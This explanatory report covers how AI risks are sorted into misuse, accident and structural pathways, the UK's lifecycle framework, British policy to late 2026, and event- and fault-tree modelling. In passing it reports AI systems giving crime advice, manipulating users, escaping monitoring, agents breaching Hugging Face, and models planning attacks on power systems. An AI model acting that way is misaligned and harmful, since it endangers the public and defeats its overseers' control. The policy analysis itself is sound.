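# How AI risk pathways are categorised and used to choose government resilience interventions

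## Misuse, accidents and structural harm as basic categories

Governments keep lists of serious risks to their countries, such as floods, pandemics and long power cuts, and use them to decide what to spend money on and which ministry should prepare for each risk. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has joined these lists in recent years, but it fits them poorly because, unlike a flood, it can contribute to many kinds of harm, including fraud, wrong diagnoses, power cuts and the slow disappearance of an occupation. A measure that works against one of these may do nothing about the rest. Officials and researchers therefore sort the harms by how they come about, most often into three categories. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do damage. In an accident, the system behaves in ways its makers or users did not intend. The third and less familiar category is structural risk,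 in which harm follows from changes AI makes to incentives, dependence or power across society, without any one misuse or failure.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on natural disasters. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page, defines a *hazard* as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption. *Exposure* means that the hazard can reach people, buildings or infrastructure, and *vulnerability* is whatever makes them more susceptible to it. If the hazard is a storm, a town at the end of a single overhead power line is exposed, and its hospital is vulnerable if the backup generator will not start. A government cannot stop the storm, but it can lower the risk by burying the line or servicing the generator. For AI, the hazard might be a model's ability to find flaws in industrial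 software. The exposure is the number of control systems that an outsider can reach over the internet, and the vulnerability lies in those that nobody has patched.

Analysts usually compare risks by combining *likelihood* (the probability of an event) and *impact* (the size of its consequences). An event with a one-in-a-hundred chance each year and damage of £10 billion has the same expected annual cost, £100 million, as an event that causes £100 million of damage every year. The two still call for different preparations, because an ordinary budget can absorb the yearly loss, while the rare event may overwhelm services that have never dealt with one. For many AI harms, likelihood is also hard to estimate because there is hardly any record of them, whereas meteorologists can estimate the likelihood of storms from decades of records.

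A list entry such as "cyberattack on the electricity network" can carry both scores and still leave an official with no idea where to step in. A *risk pathway* fills that in: it is the chain of events that leads from a source of danger, such as a model's capability, to the harm. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the chain into five steps and match each step with a kind of intervention that comes just before it. For an attack on a power grid, their scheme would run roughly like this:

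| Step | What happens | What could stop or soften it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model able to plan attacks on industrial equipment | Training that leaves the capability out or makes the model refuse |
| Diffusion | Outsiders gain access to the model | Gradual release; access only through the company's own servers |
| Use | A hostile group plans an attack with it | Avoidance: credible punishment, early detection of intruders |
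| Initial harm | The attackers take part of the grid offline | Defence: patched software, warnings shared between operators |
| Impact | Hospitals and water pumps lose power | Remedy: backup generators, rehearsed restarts |

Bernardi and colleagues admit that an analyst could divide any real case in several equally valid ways. They also note that AI often contributes to harm far less directly than cigarettes or carbon dioxide do, which makes the causal chain harder to trace.

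### The argument for a third category

By 2019, most discussion of AI risk used only two categories, misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these categories leave out a good deal. They counted any unethical use as misuse, not only deliberate damage, with malice as the clearest case. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then concentrates on that step, through punishment for the culprit, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and ethical guidelines for engineers. Often the chain is much longer, and a government could have acted earlier.

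Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this pushed governments into a war that many of them entered defensively. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

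A fairly exact test of whether a risk is structural is how much the danger would fall if one person's behaviour changed, for example if a criminal lost access or an engineer took more care. If it would fall a lot, misuse or accident describes the problem well enough, but if it would stay about the same, the cause is structural.

AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, and that situation can also shape AI. If AI helped one nuclear power to track another's submarines and missiles, the second state could no longer count on being able to retaliate, and in a crisis it might feel pressure to escalate first. The resulting war could be fought without any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe show the influence running the other way with the death of a pedestrian under an Uber test car in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, although early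 commentary had blamed its vision software. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

The Uber crash was clearly both an accident and the result of structural causes, so it does not fit into a single category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly avoid this problem by writing of a structural *perspective*, a set of questions to ask about any risk. Later writers made it a category. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) is entirely about structural risks, the International AI Safety Report has its own version of the three-way split, and Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment (systems that pursue the wrong goals) and systemic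 effects. Grey and Segerie warn that most real cases will combine several causes. An official who classifies the Uber crash only as an accident would miss the structural causes that Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to highlight.

One side of an online debate, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that the word "accident" makes negligence sound like bad luck. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied there that it doesn't have this effect for a product on the market, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thinks "structural" is the word that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. Both points are fair, and the safest course for a government is to use the categories to describe how the harm came about and to settle blame separately.

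A weakness that matters more for policy is that structural causes are harder to prove than the immediate cause of an accident. Investigators can establish that a brake was off, but historians are still arguing about the effects of the railways a century later. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also concede that the effects of technological change are very hard to predict.

### A power grid under each category

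Take a company that runs an electricity network, and suppose that the lights go out.

In cases of misuse, an attacker uses AI to help cause harm. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency and four other federal bodies warned of attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery, in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The attackers were using AI to write hostile scripts, which they disguised as monitoring tools, and energy was among the sectors they targeted most. The agencies judged that this was probably reconnaissance for later disruption. Two months later the security company Frenos published a test of ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three of the models produced a working plan in roughly 90%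 of attempts. The models only had to plan an attack, not cause a blackout, and the researchers gave them information about their targets. But the setup was simple, and a Frenos founder thought that better tools would have raised the scores.

The natural responses here are to keep the most capable models away from hostile users and to find and prosecute attackers. Access limits work less well for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run their files. In the Frenos results, the best foreign open-weight model succeeded 36.2% of the time, beating three models that the researchers placed at the frontier, which succeeded between 17.9% and 31.9% of the time.

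Accidents can happen without an attacker. Suppose the company uses a model to forecast demand, and thousands of households then install heat pumps. The model was trained on data from winters before the change, so its forecasts become inaccurate. Engineers call this drift. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with partners in Britain, Australia and several other countries, lists it among a dozen or so risks. The list also includes false alarms that distract operators and plausible but invented answers from language models. The agencies think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants that use operational technology.

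Testing and fallback systems are the answer to this version of the blackout. CISA and its partners want operators to try an AI system on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic hardware that is not in service, and only then on the live network. They also want control to return to conventional automation or to people when the system's performance falls below a set threshold. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies to AI an older argument by the sociologist Charles Perrow. He held that in complex systems with little slack, failures combine in ways no designer can foresee, so some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices. If Perrow was right, testing alone is not enough, and the fallback matters at least as much.

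In the structural version, the AI works well for years. Control-room staff stop practising manual operation, the engineers who remember it retire, and the company does not replace them because its rivals have already cut their wage bills. Most networks end up buying their AI from the same supplier. Then an ordinary problem interrupts the AI service, and a fault that would once have lasted an hour lasts two days in several regions at once.

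CISA and its partners identify dependence on AI and the loss of manual skills as risks. They recommend training, along with contracts that let the operator switch off AI features and run without a constant link to the supplier. But their guidance is voluntary and addresses owners individually. A company that keeps a full manual crew has a cost its competitors do not, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect action by a single party to fail in this kind of situation. The structural reading therefore leads to measures that bind everyone: compulsory manual drills, spare capacity that does not depend on AI, and a competition authority that monitors how many suppliers are left.

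A single blackout can fall into all three categories. An intruder gets in (misuse), the AI system has no fallback (accident), and nobody on shift knows how to run the network by hand (structural harm). An inquiry that looks only for the intruder will recommend better policing and overlook the other two problems.

### Control at the source and resilience

Some of these measures change what the AI can do or who may have it. The rest change the grid, the staff or the law around it. Bernardi and colleagues compare the choice to climate policy, where a country can both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

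Preparation of that sort builds *resilience*, the ability of a society to prevent, absorb, respond to and recover from harm. The United Nations definition, in UNDRR's *Resilience*, adds that a resilient society preserves or restores its "essential basic structures and functions". Bernardi and colleagues use the word more narrowly to mean a society's capacity to adapt by spotting a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. A *resilience intervention* is any government action that makes a harm less likely, or that limits the damage and speeds recovery. Patching a controller counts, even though it prevents the harm outright, because it doesn't require control over the attacker's AI model.

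Much resilience also does not depend on the cause of a disruption. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) relays a newspaper report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant, which shut down for four days with no effect on the country's wider supply. Key details, including the type of plant, were still unknown in August 2026. The network could evidently do without the plant, and presumably could have done so after a storm or a software fault as well.

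This has an obvious appeal for governments, almost none of which control the companies building advanced AI. A government can regulate what those companies sell on its territory, but it cannot decide what they train abroad or undo a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, and that users can strip out its safeguards by training it further. The number of developers also keeps growing. Training GPT-3, a language model from the US company OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another firm offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By the time Bernardi and colleagues wrote in 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3.

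Even the United States, home to several leading developers, has struggled to control AI at the source. It placed export controls on the Mythos and Fable models of the US company Anthropic and later revoked them. A 2026 commentary in CyberScoop called such limits a temporary solution because other developers soon catch up, among them the Chinese laboratory Z.ai with an open-weight model. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, from the Washington think tank the Stimson Center, argues that restrictions may also divert money and attention from repairing weak systems and concentrate power in a few companies and agencies. Jackson makes an economic argument that a country that loses the race to build advanced AI could still end up better off if it loses less of its gains from using the technology to accidents and attacks. That conclusion rests on hypothetical scenarios, and nobody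 has yet measured such an advantage.

Resilience also has limits. Many operators lack the money for it, and attempts to require it meet opposition. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity of water utilities, then withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Resilience also works only if something remains to recover. Grey and Segerie observe that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins the future, so only prevention helps against that kind of harm. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want adaptation alongside control at the source. They favour gradual release of new models partly because it gives everyone else time to prepare.

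### What a classification is for

A ministry's most immediate use for the categories is to find gaps in its list of risks. A list that covers only attackers and technical faults will miss structural harms, such as control-room staff forgetting how to run the grid. The categories also help to assign responsibility, because the police can pursue an intruder and a safety regulator can order a test, but neither has any power over a market with only one supplier left.

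Grey and Segerie sort risks by cause to see where to intervene, and by severity to decide what deserves attention first. The second scale is needed because knowing that a harm is structural does not show how large it is. To choose measures, an official can compare the three lists and look for items that appear on more than one. Rehearsing a grid restart belongs on all three, so it is a sensible early choice for a government that cannot yet tell which kind of blackout is most likely.

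## A framework for UK policymakers based on the life of an AI system

Misuse, accident and structural risk sort harms by their cause. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for UK policymakers, sorts them by whether they arise while a company is building an AI system, soon after people start to use it, or years later, when much of society depends on it. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) wrote the guide for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks.

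When the guide appeared in August 2023, the government had promised light, "pro-innovation" regulation in a white paper, but the prime minister was talking about AI safety abroad and preparing to host a global summit on it. Janjeva and colleagues attributed this mismatch to a lack of clarity about how to categorise the risks. They wanted one scheme to cover both existing harms and more speculative dangers, because the experts who worried about each often disagreed. They left out risks specific to one sector, such as those of autonomous weapons and AI medical devices.

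### Twelve pathways in three stages

Four of the twelve pathways, including the loss of privacy, begin in design, training and testing. Developers train large models on vast amounts of internet text, some of it about identifiable people who never had a chance to object and cannot easily find out what a company has used. Italy's privacy regulator opened an investigation into ChatGPT on such grounds in March 2023, and the service resumed there within four weeks, after changing how it presented its privacy policy to users.

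Security flaws and theft come next. Attackers can extract information about the training data from a finished model, or steal what they need to build a similar one. Janjeva and colleagues also include the environmental harm of training, which grows because developers train and retrain a model many times before release. The last pathway at this stage is dangerous capabilities and misalignment. A model may learn to mount cyberattacks, help design weapons or manipulate its users, and its developers may not be able to predict how it will pursue a goal. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, gave detailed advice on committing a robbery although its developers had trained it to be harmless. Researchers suspected that its training had included too few harmful requests, so it had learned to be informative whatever the question.

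Deployment brings three more pathways: accidents, malicious use and tolerance for error. Accidents can come from a failure of *robustness* (an unfamiliar input makes the system malfunction), *specification* (the system pursues a goal slightly different from the one its developer intended) or *assurance* (nobody can properly monitor or control the system while it runs). An AI traffic system's robustness might fail when extreme weather coincides with heavy congestion and unusually shaped vehicles. Malicious use covers attacks on digital, physical and political security. Tolerance for error depends on how an algorithm is used. An advertiser loses almost nothing if an algorithm shows somebody the wrong advertisement, but a public body that uses a similar algorithm to allocate social care may deny it to a person who needs it. Janjeva and colleagues mention concerns about the Department for Work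 and Pensions' use of machine learning to predict which new claims for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, were likely to be fraudulent or incorrect.

The five pathways of long-term diffusion are all structural risks:

- **Jobs.** AI may displace workers while the owners of the systems grow richer. Some of the damage had already begun by 2023 among the people who label training data, often in countries with no minimum wage and often with very graphic material in front of them.
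- **Discrimination.** Police records contain too much about some communities and medical research too little about others. A model trained on them may overrate a person's likelihood of offending, or miss an illness.
- **Reliable public information.** Societies need trustworthy information to act together, an ability that Janjeva and colleagues call epistemic security. AI can spread falsehoods and fake the marks of a reliable source. Their example was domestic: during the early 2024 US presidential campaign, the Republican National Committee and Ron DeSantis's team both circulated AI-generated images.
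- **Geopolitical instability.** States that expect a decisive advantage from AI may take greater risks to get it first. Military decisions that rely on AI may also leave leaders less time than they had in the Cold War.
- **Concentrated wealth and power.** Money buys computing power, which helps a company build better models. These attract users, whose data improve the next model.

The stages fit some of these pathways badly. Bias often enters through the training data, and the labellers finish their work before anyone uses the product. Yet both pathways appear under long-term diffusion, the stage where the harm becomes widespread, whereas privacy and environmental damage appear under the stage where they begin. Janjeva and colleagues acknowledge that some risks cut across stages, but the ambiguity is awkward because their main rule for choosing measures depends on knowing where a risk starts.

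### Intervening where a risk first arises

According to that rule, a policy works best at the point in the lifecycle where the risk first arises. The argument is that one general-purpose model may end up in hospitals, banks and power stations, and no regulator can foresee every use. If the developer removes a flaw during training, it is gone from all of them. Janjeva and colleagues also expect measures aimed at the source to be more precise, and so to interfere less with useful innovation.

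The framework orders its responses using the *mitigation hierarchy* from environmental impact assessment. In the usual version, a company planning a road first tries to avoid a wetland, then to minimise the damage, then to restore what it harmed, and only as a last resort to compensate by creating a wetland elsewhere. With an algorithm that flags benefit claims, a ministry could avoid the harm by leaving the decision to staff, or reduce it by having a caseworker check every flag. If it had already stopped payments wrongly, it could reinstate them and compensate anyone who had fallen into debt. The hierarchy is less useful for a stolen model, because nobody can recover it.

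Janjeva and colleagues give policymakers three goals: to make AI development visible, to promote best practices, and to create incentives and enforce rules. Each goal supports the next, because a government cannot recommend good practice for models it knows nothing about, or fairly punish a company for ignoring a standard that nobody has set. Across the three goals and three stages they describe 25 policy options and single out nine recommendations. CMS Law-Now, a law firm's briefing service, marked which options correspond to the recommendations, and they fall as follows:

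| Goal | Design, training and testing | Deployment and use | Long-term diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Developers report on their models to regulators | Government collects and analyses incidents | Government tracks job losses, the pace of innovation and public attitudes |
| Best practices | Training methods that protect privacy | Impact assessments before release, monitoring afterwards | Watermarks and detection tools for AI-generated content |
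| Incentives and enforcement | Investment in AI assurance; licensing or registration of developers | "Red lines" for autonomous agents; legal liability | None |

Licensing, registration and liability form a single recommendation, which is why nine recommendations make ten entries. A model report would cover the system's purpose, training data, computing power and test results. One of the privacy methods is federated learning, in which a model learns from data such as patient records while they stay on each hospital's own computers. AI assurance means independent audits and standards that let developers show that a system is trustworthy. The red lines would keep people in control of functions such as the power supply and the nuclear deterrent. Janjeva and colleagues expected licensing to take many years, so they suggested first registering those who train the most sophisticated language models.

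For structural harms, the headline recommendations are limited to measuring trends and labelling content. The 25 options include stronger measures, such as public computing facilities to reduce the dominance of a few companies and "windfall clauses" to redistribute the gains of the most successful ones, but none became a headline recommendation. No option deals specifically with environmental damage, although model reports would record computing use. The framework can therefore include a pathway but give officials very few ways to address it.

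### AI-assisted bioweapons from training to release

The framework works better for biological weapons. Janjeva and colleagues describe how somebody could repurpose a drug-discovery model to design toxins, or misuse a "cloud lab", an automated laboratory, to make and test pathogens. They rely on papers from 2020 and 2022 about what might be possible, not on actual attacks. They do not trace the case through the lifecycle, but readers can do so using their policy options.

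During training, the developer would report the model's purpose and test results to the government. Outside auditors would check whether the model could help with weapons, and a licensing authority, if there were one, could refuse a licence to a developer whose model exceeded a set capability level. Computer security also matters at this stage, because a thief who copied the model would avoid every later check.

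The available safeguards then depend on how the company releases the model. If it keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, an assessment before release can determine which customers get the biological functions, and monitoring can pick up suspicious requests. The company can also pay outside researchers to look for ways round its safeguards. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it gives up most of this control. For open release specifically, Janjeva and colleagues propose only clearer communication about the security risks above a certain level of capability. Three years later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed weak safeguards for "irreversible release" as a separate gap.

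Once the model is in use, systematic incident collection could reveal failed attempts. A red line could also forbid the AI in a cloud lab to start making a biological agent without a person's approval.

The framework has no options beyond that point. A country facing an outbreak needs disease surveillance, vaccines and hospital beds, and the 25 options include none of these. Long-term diffusion covers gradual change, so a sudden disaster after deployment does not fit easily into the framework. CLTR took up that problem in 2025 in separate work on preparing the UK for an AI emergency.

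### Setting priorities without comparing risks

Janjeva and colleagues state that they do not try to quantify or compare risks. They limited their scope partly because other frameworks already estimated likelihood and severity. This also allowed them to include both biased policing and engineered pathogens without judging which matters more.

The drawback is that the framework doesn't help a minister with money for one new team choose which of two to fund. "As early as possible" ranks the measures against a single pathway, but not the pathways themselves. An official can still favour measures that serve several pathways, such as rehearsing the restart of a power grid. Model reporting does well on this test because one document would be relevant to privacy, energy use and dangerous capabilities. But the number of pathways a measure touches is a poor guide to its value, since a narrow measure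 against a pandemic could easily prevent more harm than a broad one against several minor nuisances.

A House of Lords committee did make the comparison in its February 2024 report on large language models. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the committee defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage. It thought such an event was unlikely within three years but could not rule it out, and it found no agreed warning signs. Research Live (2024) reported that the committee called fears for human existence "exaggerated" and wanted policymakers to focus on more immediate issues, including cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material.

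A minister can argue with a judgement like that because it comes with a threshold and a time limit. Yet the committee also called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, which is close to what the lifecycle framework recommends without any ranking. The ranking may hardly matter for a measure that guards against both common and catastrophic harms, but it does matter when there isn't enough staff and money for every measure. Officials then have to use tools such as the National Risk Register or the government's separate AI risk register.

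### The main recommendations by late 2026

Britain has the expertise for two of the recommendations, model reporting and assessment before release, but not the legal powers. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, employs more than 100 technical specialists, but developers give it access to their models voluntarily. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, even though developers had agreed to such access at the November 2023 summit. Without a legal right to access, the government has had to negotiate for it. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament in October, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said that the government had been working with the companies and the United States "to retain access" and that AISI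 was now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The UK had no statutory access to models, no requirement for evidence of safety before release and no power to halt a deployment. AISI can therefore find a serious danger but must rely on the company to act. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan asked developers not to release a system whose risks they cannot adequately control.

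Incident collection has come closest to becoming law. The government said in October that it would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and water supplies. It tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, and secondary legislation and consultation will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly, as a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. How far the power reaches will depend a good deal on the secondary legislation.

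Experience elsewhere suggests that a duty to report incidents can easily fail to serve its purpose. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes what happened after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026. Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. In 2023 Janjeva and colleagues hoped that collecting incidents systematically would reveal patterns. It can only do so if the reporting threshold covers the important incidents and someone investigates their causes.

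Licensing has made the least progress. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* records that an earlier government was drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of the most advanced AI. But in November 2026 the committee of MPs found that the UK still had no legislative framework for these systems.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out the weaknesses of existing protections before, during and after deployment, much as a lifecycle framework would. The committee wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (2026), the committee's 20 recommendations would place due diligence duties on AI developers as well as on the organisations that deploy their systems.

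### Early intervention in a country with few developers

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he worried Britain might lose access to the most advanced models as a result. Officials also feared that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American systems. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds attributed the weakness of British law to the United States and China dominating the development of these models.

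Janjeva and colleagues acknowledged that countries that deploy AI often have no insight into how foreign companies build it, and few ways to change those companies' incentives short of giving up the technology. Companies can also use the promise of investment to win concessions from governments. The researchers still thought that Britain could test measures at home and then persuade other countries to adopt them.

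Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The Hugging Face case, in which an American company reported to European authorities, lends this some support. But the EU is a much larger market, so Britain cannot count on the same treatment. Byrne's argument depends on whether a developer would give up its British customers to avoid tests it already allows voluntarily. A short test with a predictable timetable seems unlikely to drive developers away. A power to delay or forbid a release, which AISI lacks, would be a much greater burden.

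Models that anyone can download are harder still to influence, because a foreign laboratory that publishes one and sells nothing in Britain has no British sales to lose. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, conceded that open distribution makes it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island", and pointed to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Britain can intervene during the training of these models only through agreements with other states.

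Clearer categories would not settle this dispute, because Reynolds's objection concerns bargaining power and would stand even if every minister accepted the same twelve pathways. Janjeva and colleagues had set out to clear up a different problem, confusion over which risks to address. Breese (2026) described much the same confusion in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reporting that in October the government was still struggling to agree which risks its rules should cover.

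The government has moved faster where it needs little permission from developers. In two pilot programmes, its cyber experts used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments, and in October Narayan announced an urgent extension of the work. This work comes late under the rule of intervening where a risk first arises, because it assumes that attackers will have capable models. But a more useful rule for a country in this position would be to act at the earliest stage it can influence. That may be the point of sale for a model sold by a foreign company or, for a model that anyone can download, the hospital or control room it could be used to attack.

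## Modelling a pathway step by step to find where to intervene

A government that wants to act at the earliest stage it can influence needs to know what the stages are. The twelve lifecycle pathways show roughly when a risk arises, but not what has to happen between, say, the theft of a model and a blackout. Several groups of researchers have tried to work out those steps and, where they can, estimate how likely each one is. They draw on many existing lists of AI risks, which are hard to combine.

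### Two ways to sort 1,612 risks

The AI Risk Repository is a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere built from existing classifications of AI risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) started with 43 documents in *The AI Risk Repository*. By March 2025 they had added 22 more, bringing the database to 1,612 risks from 65 classifications.

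Slattery and colleagues wanted a single scheme, but some of the documents listed broad causes, such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others listed particular hazards, such as noisy training data. A broad cause can lead to many hazards, and one hazard can have several causes, so they made two taxonomies.

The causal taxonomy covers *entity* (whether a human or an AI system causes the risk), *intent* (whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal) and *timing* (whether it occurs before or after deployment). Each has an "other" option for unclear cases. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains:

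- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Misuse corresponds roughly to a human cause and an intended result, and most accidents to an AI cause and an unintended result. Structural risk has no matching combination of cause and intent, but many of its examples, such as concentrated power and competitive races, fall under the socioeconomic domain.

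The source documents attribute 41% of the risks to AI systems and 39% to humans. They place 62% after deployment and 13% before it. These shares measure what people have written about, not how likely each risk is. For example, competitive races make up 1% of the entries, but this is not evidence that a race is unlikely.

The causal taxonomy also covers only the origin of a risk. An official can use it to look up risks that people cause deliberately after deployment, but not to find out what those people have to do next or who could intervene.

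### A pathway from useful AI to lost autonomy

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) adds the missing steps for six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Chin first describes each risk on seven dimensions and links each dimension to measures that could apply to many risks.

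| Dimension | Question | A measure that may help |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does somebody mean to do harm? | Identity checks on customers |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted? | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Entity | Do humans, AI systems or both cause the harm? | Ways to observe what AI agents do |
| Polarity | Is one agent responsible, or do several interact? | Maps of how agents interact |
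| Linearity | Is the path direct, or does it involve feedback and cascades? | Analysis of the whole system, not only its parts |
| Reach | Does the harm fall on those involved or on third parties? | Impact assessments |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or a consequence of another effect? | Evaluation in real use |

Weapons and cyberattacks are classified almost identically, as intentional, competent, single-agent, linear and first-order. Gradual loss of control is unintentional, involves many agents and follows a non-linear path. Geopolitical conflict is the only second-order risk of the six, because it results from the race to develop AI rather than from the use of AI.

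Some of the labels are debatable. Chin classes the reach of weapons as confined to those involved, although most victims of such an attack would have had no part in it. Chin's discussion of gradual loss of control describes competency and order as variable, but the summary table lists the pathway as competent and first-order. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective, so an official should use them to look for possible interventions and not treat them as measurements.

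Each pathway has a hazard, an event that releases it and a consequence. In the pathway for gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is the displacement of human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. Capable systems come into wide use, then push people out of paid work until many can no longer afford basic necessities.

There is little to do at the start of this chain, because the hazard is a technology that people largely want. Chin therefore places most of the measures later, where they manage how AI enters society and make sure that people's economic needs are met. For example, an income that does not depend on having a job would prevent displacement from leading to poverty. Chin agrees with the case for acting early but considers early action insufficient. This pathway shows why, since Janjeva and colleagues' rule of intervening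 where a risk first arises would direct attention to the one step that hardly anybody wants to prevent.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that a pathway should also allow for intervening events. The obvious one here is that a government taxes the gains from AI and supports people who are out of work. The pathway leads to catastrophe only if governments fail to do this, or do it too late.

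Chin compares the pathway to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices fell and recovered within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. One very large sell order set off selling by high-frequency trading algorithms, which had spread through the market over several years. The crash supports the idea that slow adoption can create the conditions for a sudden failure. It is weaker evidence for the pathway as a whole, because the market recovered almost at once and, as Chin notes, nobody lost their autonomy.

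### Event trees and fault trees

Nuclear engineers have drawn chains of this kind for half a century. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

An *event tree* runs forward from something that has gone wrong. At each safeguard it splits into two branches, one where the safeguard works and one where it fails. For an electricity network, the tree might start with an intruder in the control system. If monitoring catches the intruder, the branch ends there. If not, the tree splits again on whether the fallback system takes over, and then on whether staff can restart the grid by hand.

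A *fault tree* works backward from an outcome, such as a hospital losing power, to its causes, which are joined by AND or OR gates. The hospital loses power only if the grid fails AND the backup generator fails, so preventing either failure keeps the power on. The grid may fail because of an attack OR a storm OR a faulty forecast, so preventing one of these leaves the others. Engineers look for the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the outcome, because preventing any one failure in a combination stops that combination from causing it.

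*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies both methods to AI. Its forward search starts with something the system can do, knows or has access to, such as the internet, and follows the effects until they reach people, society or the natural world. Its backward search keeps the analysis tied to real harms by starting with a harm and working out what would have to be true for it to happen. Mass manipulation, for instance, would require a system with sophisticated reasoning and detailed knowledge of human behaviour.

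They also ask assessors to consider what happens both when an AI system fails and when it performs well. A reactor is dangerous mainly when something breaks, but an AI system can also be dangerous when it does a task competently, such as planning an attack.

### A pathway with invented numbers

Suppose an electricity network company wants to estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attack will leave hospitals without power next year. The numbers in this example are invented. The chance that a hostile group obtains a capable model is 0.5. If it does, the chance that it breaks into the control system is 0.2. If it breaks in, the chance that the fallback system fails and the hospitals lose power is 0.1. Multiplying the three gives 0.01, or 1%.

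Halving any one of these numbers halves the result to 0.5%, so the company should look for the step that is cheapest to halve. Equal reductions in percentage points have different effects depending on the step. Taking five points off the chance of obtaining a model (0.5 to 0.45) lowers the total only to 0.9%. The same reduction lowers it to 0.75% when applied to the chance of a break-in, and to 0.5% when applied to the chance of fallback failure.

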